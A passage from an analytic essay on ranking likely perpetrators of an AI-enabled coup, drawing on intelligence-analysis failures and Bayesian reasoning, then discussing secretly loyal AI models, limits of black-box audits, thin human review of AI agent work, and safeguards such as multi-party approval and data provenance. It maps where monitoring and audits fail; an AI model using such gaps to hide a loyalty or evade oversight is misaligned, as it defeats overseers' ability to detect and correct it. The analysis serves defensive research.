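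The table's layout may also matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that people showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence was in columns. The usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, did not reduce the bias. The same few researchers ran all three studies, so replications by people with no stake in the debate would be useful.

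Earlier tests were smaller and gave mixed results. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), describes two experiments published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment with 24 people, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only in those without experience as intelligence analysts, partly because the experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. Some academic studies have found that appointing a devil's advocate can make a group more confident in the view it already preferred.

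Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished papers from American intelligence agencies and found visible use of structured techniques in 18 of them. These 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. This gives some support for using the techniques to notice neglected actors, but the reviewers judged the papers' quality themselves and did not check whether the forecasts came true. None of the 18 papers used a technique to answer a factual question about the present, such as whether a particular actor is now plotting.

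None of these experiments tested the deception checklist or red teaming. The U.S. Army's manual *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), published the year after the British experiment, still included ACH, the key assumptions check and red teaming. The evidence supports using these techniques to make a list more complete but gives little reason to trust them to rank it, so an analyst still needs base rates and detection probabilities.

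### Correcting a ranking of five candidates

Suppose an analyst is ranking the possible leaders of an AI-enabled coup in one country over the next five years. He considers company heads, the head of state, intelligence agencies (including factions inside them), technical insiders and unknown actors. Each row in the table covers all actors of one kind.

He first calculates a naive score by multiplying each candidate's motive by the chance that an attempt would succeed, which combines opportunity and means. He rates motive by the evidence he has come across, so company heads get the highest figure because many published scenarios are about them. Unknown actors get zero because he has seen no evidence of their motives.

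To correct the score, he replaces the motive he first entered with a base rate. He also estimates the probability of detection, counting only signs that an innocent actor would not show. He has found no such sign for anyone, so he lowers each base rate using the earlier formula for silence and multiplies the result by the same chance of success.

| Candidate | Motive first entered | Chance of success | Naive score | Base rate | Detection probability | Corrected score |
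|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | 10% | 25% | 2.50% | 6% | 50% | 0.77% |
| Head of state | 5% | 40% | 2.00% | 6% | 20% | 1.94% |
| Intelligence agencies | 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 3% | 10% | 0.41% |
| Technical insiders | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 4% | 20% | 0.06% |
| Unknown actors | 0% | 10% | 0.00% | 2% | 5% | 0.19% |

These numbers are illustrative, and only the head of state's base rate comes from historical data. Past self-coups suggest a yearly risk of 1.2%, or about 6% over five years, which may be too high for an established democracy. The head of state's detection probability is low because most of his preparations would have an innocent explanation.

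After the correction, the head of state overtakes the company heads and unknown actors overtake technical insiders, while the intelligence agencies stay third. The combined share of the three less visible groups rises from about 4% of the total to about 20%, so the naive ranking badly underrated them, but the two groups of visible leaders still hold the top two places. In this example, only the weaker form of the charge against the rankings is true.

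Most of the correction comes from base rates. If the analyst adjusted only for them and ignored detection, the less visible groups would already have about 16% of the total, and every group would have the same place as in the final ranking.

The order depends on guesses that another analyst could reasonably dispute. If the agencies' base rate were 5.7% instead of 3%, their score would equal that of company heads, but they would need a base rate of about 14% to match the head of state. If most company heads who might seize power are opportunists, their detection probability is close to zero and their score rises to 1.5%. A key assumptions check could help the analyst find the inputs that matter this much, and a red team could help question the agencies' 15% chance of success.

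Concealment can keep any of these scores from falling, but it can't raise one above its starting value. Even if nobody could ever detect a plot inside an intelligence agency, the agencies' score would be 3% times 15%, or 0.45%, barely higher than the 0.41% in the table. To justify a higher score, the analyst would need a reason to think that agencies plot or succeed more often than he had assumed.

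### How silence can seem to confirm a plot

Some analysts have exceeded that limit by treating missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. This mistake is easy to make because it resembles a true claim.

Suppose that 3% of actors are plotters who hide their plans well and another 2% are careless plotters. Suppose also that a search would find 90% of the careless plotters but only 5% of the well-hidden ones. If the search finds nothing on an actor, the chance that the actor is a careless plotter falls from 2% to 0.2%, while the chance that the actor is a well-hidden one falls only from 3% to 2.9%. The overall chance that the actor is plotting falls from 5% to 3.1%.

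But if he is plotting after all, the probability that he is hiding it well has risen from 60% to 93%. The analyst can conclude that any missed plot is very likely skilful, but not that a skilful plot probably exists.

### Iraq, Team B and Angleton

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in more than 700 inspections. American investigators found none after the invasion either.

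A presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding them well. In effect, they demanded proof that the weapons did not exist. The commission found that the analysts were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam, and RAND later quoted this judgement in a study of American intelligence analysis.

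The analysts had reason to expect concealment, but they overcorrected for having underestimated Iraq before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American intelligence had realised, and Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995.

The analysts could have remained strongly suspicious after the inspections even if they had reasoned well. Suppose, for illustration, that they began 90% sure Iraq had stockpiles and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding any that existed. Finding nothing should have lowered their confidence to about 82%, and a second, independent search of the same quality should have lowered it to about 69%. The analysts were wrong to give the missing evidence so little weight, and would have been wrong to do so even if the weapons had turned up.

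According to the commission, analysts also wrongly concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons more often in 2002, partly because satellites were photographing the suspected sites more often. The question they asked may have contributed too. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because it presupposes that the weapons exist.

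The Team B exercise of 1976 also followed an earlier underestimate. American intelligence had predicted too few Soviet missiles during the 1960s, and critics thought its estimates were still too optimistic. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outside experts to write rival assessments using the agency's secret evidence. Richard Pipes, a historian at Harvard, led the panel on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B.

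Team B considered whether the Soviet Union could find American submarines without listening for them, for example by detecting their wakes. The Soviets had spent heavily on research, but American intelligence had found no such system in service. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. A simpler explanation was that the research had not yet produced anything good enough to deploy.

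Soviet submarines eventually carried wake sensors, although there is no public evidence that these could reliably find American missile submarines. Even if the guess was partly right, it was a poor inference from the evidence available in 1976. Analysts who reason like this will sometimes be right, which may lead them to trust the method where it fails.

Pipes and his colleagues took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did, so the exercise tested only whether the agency's estimate was too mild. A panel looking for reasons to be less worried might have been just as useful. Artner and colleagues reviewed a much later CIA paper that used a Team A and a Team B, and thought it should have made clear whether the teams really disagreed or were only playing roles.

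James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, went further than either group. He had been a friend of Kim Philby, who turned out to be a Soviet agent, so he had good reason to fear well-placed spies. In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the United States. Angleton believed his claims that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA and that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn.

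Golitsyn's warning made his story very hard to disprove. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of it, Angleton took this as a sign that Nosenko was one of the false defectors. The CIA's Soviet division agreed and imprisoned Nosenko for more than three years without trial. The agency later concluded he was genuine and compensated him.

Angleton's staff investigated dozens of CIA officers and found no mole. One of his own investigators, Clare Petty, eventually concluded that the most likely mole was Angleton. Several of the officers under investigation lost their jobs or saw their careers stall, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the agency to compensate some of them. The search also harmed the CIA's main work, because officers who suspected every Soviet volunteer of being a plant were reluctant to recruit any.

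The search did harm in other countries too. In 1965 the Norwegian authorities arrested Ingeborg Lygren, following a lead from Golitsyn about a secretary at Norway's embassy in Moscow. She was innocent, and they released her after about three months. As in the anthrax investigation, the investigators were right about the kind of person to look for but suspected the wrong one. The real spy, Gunvor Haavik, had worked at the same embassy and continued spying until her arrest in 1977.

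The CIA's reaction to Angleton may have caused the opposite error. Some critics of the agency argue that distaste for mole hunts made it slow to look for a spy after it began losing its Soviet agents in 1985. Aldrich Ames, who had betrayed many of them, was not arrested until 1994.

### Keeping suspicion testable

Probability theory offers a simple test for suspicion of this kind. Before an investigation, the probability that someone is plotting has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

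P(plot) = P(sign) × P(plot, given a sign) + P(no sign) × P(plot, given no sign)

Suppose an analyst starts at 5%, expects to find a sign 13.5% of the time, and would raise the probability to 30% if he found one. For the average to stay at 5%, finding no sign has to lower it to about 1.1%. If he would become more suspicious whatever he found, his probabilities contradict one another. He should have started with a higher figure, and would have had no reason to investigate.

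The most practical way to apply this is to write down in advance which results would lower suspicion, and by how much. An analyst who thinks there is a 3% chance of a plot inside an agency might estimate that a review of the agency's AI logs would catch half of such plots. He should record that a clean review will lower his estimate to about 1.5%. If he later calls the clean logs a sign of careful planning, his colleagues can compare that with what he wrote.

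Analysts using ACH are already supposed to name future events that would change their minds, but they don't always name useful ones. In the British experiment, 7 of the 25 trained analysts named none. The other 18 suggested 68 events, of which 22 would have supported their conclusion, 19 would have counted against it and 27 could have done either.

The analyst should also assign a probability to concealment before he searches. If he assumes at first that 60% of plotters would hide well, he shouldn't decide afterwards that all of them would. An explanation becomes less likely with each additional person who has to be part of the deception. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mole exists, and the analyst's theory requires two defectors to be lying as well. If each has an even chance of lying when there is a mole, and their chances are independent, the complete theory has a probability of only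 2.5%. Angleton grew more suspicious as the number of supposed liars increased, when he should have grown less confident in the whole story.

An analyst can also estimate a method's false-alarm rate by testing it on actors he has no reason to suspect. None of the techniques provides such an estimate. The deception checklist may flag nearly every intelligence agency and AI company, because nearly all of them have secrets, the means to mislead people and control over important sources. If it does, the analyst can't use it to tell which of them is plotting.

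### The costs of each mistake

The right level of suspicion for taking action depends on the harm from missing a plotter, M, and the harm from wrongly acting against an innocent person, W. If acting would certainly stop a real plot, and p is the probability that the suspect is plotting, action is worthwhile when:

pM > (1 − p)W, which means p > W / (M + W)

If missing a plotter would be 99 times as harmful as a wrongful dismissal, the formula sets the threshold for dismissal at a 1% chance that someone is a plotter. A coup could easily seem 10,000 times as harmful, which would lower the threshold to about 0.01% and make nearly everyone with the relevant access a target. The same reasoning can justify almost any measure if an analyst treats the possible harm as almost unlimited.

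The formula favours action too much because it assumes that acting always stops the plot. If accomplices would carry on nine times out of ten, the 1% threshold rises to about 9%. The formula also leaves out the effect of a wrongful accusation on everyone else. Real hidden actors could become harder to find, because honest employees may stop reporting concerns if they expect to become suspects, and genuine informants may stay away, as they did from Angleton's CIA.

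Investigations can also help people who are already powerful. Chun Doo-hwan used a murder inquiry to take power in South Korea, and the company head in the AI Futures Project's story invents an inquiry to get the access he needs. If analysts convince people that hidden traitors are everywhere, presidents and company heads will find it easier to demand loyalty tests, wider surveillance and exemptions for themselves. Moving hidden actors up a ranking could therefore increase the risk from visible ones.

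Missing a real threat is still dangerous. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the missiles were already on their way. Moore (2007), in *Critical Thinking and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that more critical thinking would have made a difference, and that the analysts did too little to find evidence against their own view. But analysts can also warn too often. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (CIA, 2004), in a list of what policymakers want from analysts, cautions that policymakers will ignore anyone who over-warns, even at their own peril.

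How much evidence an analyst needs depends on what the analyst recommends. Checking who has access to a model takes little effort and accuses nobody, so a small probability can justify it. Secretly monitoring one employee does more harm if he is innocent, and dismissing or arresting him does much more, so these steps need evidence about him in particular. In the sample ranking, the chance that someone in an intelligence agency is plotting is about 2.7% after a search finds nothing. That could justify checking who can use the agency's most powerful AI systems, but not calling any of its officers a plotter.

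## Audits and safeguards when the suspect is unknown

A ranking of power-seekers can determine whom auditors investigate. Auditors who suspect that an AI model has a secret loyalty (an undisclosed disposition to serve one actor) have to guess who that actor is before they can write good tests. If company heads and hostile governments top their list, they will test for those loyalties first and may run out of money before they test for others.

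### Why auditors need names

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside tests of small experimental models detected little when the auditors didn't know the principal. Knowing the principal improved detection, but it stayed low. They used small samples, and suggest that examining a model's internal workings might do better.

Auditors can't make up for this by testing for loyalty to everyone. A secretly loyal model may behave normally in most circumstances, so auditors have to test for loyalty to each possible principal in each plausible circumstance, and repeat every test. If they try 40 circumstances and run each test 20 times, each principal takes 800 runs. Testing for 25 principals would then take 20,000 runs, and 2,000 principals would take 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to choose candidates by how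 threatening they seem, which means relying on a ranking.

Models with no secret loyalty can also give answers that look loyal. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because nobody had deliberately given it one.

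Musk would be near the top of any list of principals for an xAI model, so this was an easy case for a test that starts from names. But a positive result would have shown only that the model gave his opinions special weight. An investigator would have needed xAI's internal records to find out whether somebody had arranged for it to do so.

### Whether the list is short enough

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that researchers should prioritise this problem. They think technical defences are necessary because secret loyalties are designed to escape the public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation that may be able to deal with loyalties a company declares openly. They are hopeful because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so auditors can start with the people who might want one, whereas the bad aims a model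 develops by accident could be almost anything.

Dave Banerjee, who also co-wrote the report on tampering that ranks nation-states first, estimates how many people might be principals in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026). He suggests about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Everyone else inside the companies with access to the training systems adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals. These are rough guesses, but he considers either number small enough to manage.

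The list covers more hidden actors than it seems to. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer to plant a loyalty in a model, the model will probably serve the foreign government, which is already on the list even though nobody suspects the engineer. Companies can also use their access records to list their own technical staff, including people outsiders have never heard of.

A covert faction in an army or an intelligence agency is much harder to include. Muammar Gaddafi would not have been among the 25 most worrying people in Libya in 1969. A broad entry such as "the army" would cover him in a ranking but not in an audit, because a model loyal to an unknown captain might show no special loyalty to the army as a whole.

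Suppose that, of 100 secretly loyal models, 60 serve one of the 25 high-priority principals, 20 serve one of 2,000 insiders, and 20 serve someone on no list. Suppose also that tests catch half of the loyalties they look for, a much higher rate than Lamerton and Roger achieved. Testing for the 25 principals would expose 30 models. Testing for the 2,000 insiders would then expose 10 more, but would take 80 times as much work. The auditor would be right to start with the high-priority names, since each accounts, on average, for 240 times as many of the models as each insider does.

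That would leave 60 models undetected, including all 20 that serve someone on no list. If the tests caught 90% of the loyalties they looked for, only 28 models would go undetected, but those same 20 would be among them. As the tests improve, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from people the auditor didn't think of.

An auditor could also set aside some tests for insiders chosen at random. Testing for 100 of the 2,000 each year would give each insider a 5% chance of being the subject of a test. That might discourage some plotters, and Banerjee argues that defenders should aim to deter attempts even if they can't make success impossible. Random testing would not deter a faction that knew its leader wasn't on any list.

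### Safeguards that need no suspect

Other safeguards make tampering harder or more visible whoever is behind it. The table compares them with tests for named principals. The last column is inferred, because nobody has tried these measures against a real AI-enabled coup.

| Safeguard | Needs a named suspect | Main cost | Hidden actors it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for loyalty to particular people | Yes | Many repeated tests for each name | Anyone not on the list |
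| Approval by several people | No | Slower work | A faction whose members approve one another's changes |
| Records of training data | No | Storage and slower research | Someone who controls the records |
| Limits that bind executives | No | Slower decisions and less secrecy for the company | Plotters in an agency with its own copy of a model |
| Whistleblower channels | No | False accusations and leaks of trade secrets | A lone plotter with AI accomplices |
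| Several independent suppliers | No | Higher spending and more companies handling sensitive work | A foreign service with agents in every supplier |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a model before it goes into use, and that somebody independent check that the model in use is the one they approved. They want similar rules for changes to the training data and to the filters that screen it. If 1% of the staff are corrupt and the company picks two approvers at random, both will be corrupt only about once in 10,000 times. But a plotter who can choose his approvers needs only one accomplice, as Bunn and Sagan's warning about insiders who work together implies.

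Approval is also a weak safeguard if the approvers can't follow what they are approving. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. With so much to check, reviewers have to either approve work without examining it or pass the checking to more AI agents.

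Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI systems with harmful aims of their own, but a human plotter could exploit the same weakness. If AI agents do the checking, anyone who secretly controls those agents also controls the approvals. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but these people are mostly senior, such as chief executives and chief scientists. Approval rules may therefore restrain engineers much more than their bosses.

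Records of training data can expose tampering before anyone has a suspect. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data in its plan for companies with good security. Lamerton and Roger got their most encouraging result by having another AI model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set looked. Five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted when 12.5% of the data was tampered with, compared with one of three when the share was about 3%.

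Those are very small numbers, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past such checks. Random samples would also tend to miss much rarer tampering, so a company would need to check far more of its data to catch it.

Banerjee and Aarne say that a complete history of a model's training would include a copy of the model at every step, which would probably create major storage problems. For example, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

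A cheaper option is for a company to record where each piece of data came from and who changed it. If somebody later found tampering, investigators could use those records to trace the person responsible, even if nobody had suspected him. Banerjee points out that a company only has to catch such a person once, because it can then dismiss him and other companies can refuse to hire him. Catching one person works less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can send somebody else.

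Banerjee and Aarne note that executives are harder to restrain because they can often present unusual access as a business need. Banerjee suggests monitoring what people ask AI systems to do. He expects that anyone planting a secret loyalty would need help from an AI research system and would have to explain the goal in fairly plain language. Monitoring those requests should be easier than monitoring everything the AI systems do, but it would have to cover the company head's requests too.

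Someone the head can't dismiss would also need to hold the logs. An outside inspector could do this but would learn the company's secrets and might misuse them. A board poses less risk to those secrets, but directors who owe their seats to the head may not challenge him.

A whistleblower channel depends on someone other than the plotter noticing something. If five people know about a plot and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 5%. If a safe channel raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 23%. The channel is no help against a plotter who has replaced his accomplices with AI systems. It must also lead to someone outside the plot, because reporting a chief executive to his own office would only warn him.

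Governments could also protect themselves by buying models from several companies. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that officials use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check one another's work. Banerjee thinks this would work because a single principal is unlikely to get into every company. Suppose that each of three suppliers has an independent 2% chance of having a secretly loyal model. The chance that at least one is compromised rises to 5.9%, but the chance that at least two are is only 0.12%, so officials are much less likely to be left without an honest model to contradict a disloyal one.

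A well-resourced intelligence service might make that calculation wrong. If there were a 0.5% chance that one service had agents in all three companies, the chance that several models were compromised would be at least 0.5%, about four times the figure above. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others. The weaker models might then be unable to detect what the leading one was doing.

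### When a safeguard moves the risk

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, worries more broadly about measures aimed at particular kinds of power grab. According to Qureshi's summary of their December 2025 80,000 Hours interview, she considers audits for secret loyalties helpful but thinks they could backfire by making one actor less likely to succeed and another more likely to, without reducing the total risk.

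Suppose that a company head has a 4% chance of seizing power, a president 3% and a covert faction 1%, for a total of 8%. A new audit cuts the company head's chance to 2%. If a government office runs the audit and this gives the president more control over the company's models, the president's chance might rise to 4.5%. The total would then be 7.5%, only half a percentage point lower, even though the company head's chance fell by two points. If the president's chance rose to 5%, the total would still be 8%. These numbers are illustrative, but an audit's effect on its target is a poor measure of its value because the audit can also increase the risk from other actors.

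Shifting control to auditors can also help hidden actors. An audit office would have access to many companies' models and would know which loyalties nobody was testing for. A faction inside that office would be better placed to exploit those gaps than most of the people it investigated. Splitting the work among several auditors would make such abuse harder, but would also give more people access to the models.

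Hadshar leans towards measures that would help against many kinds of power grab, although she is unsure which deserve priority. She favours more openness about what companies and governments can do with AI and what deals they make. She also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, not just the executive branch, to have access to frontier models. Wider access would give more people a chance to notice a plot without having to guess who was behind it. It would help least against a faction whose work was classified, because people can't use a model to analyse records they aren't allowed to see.
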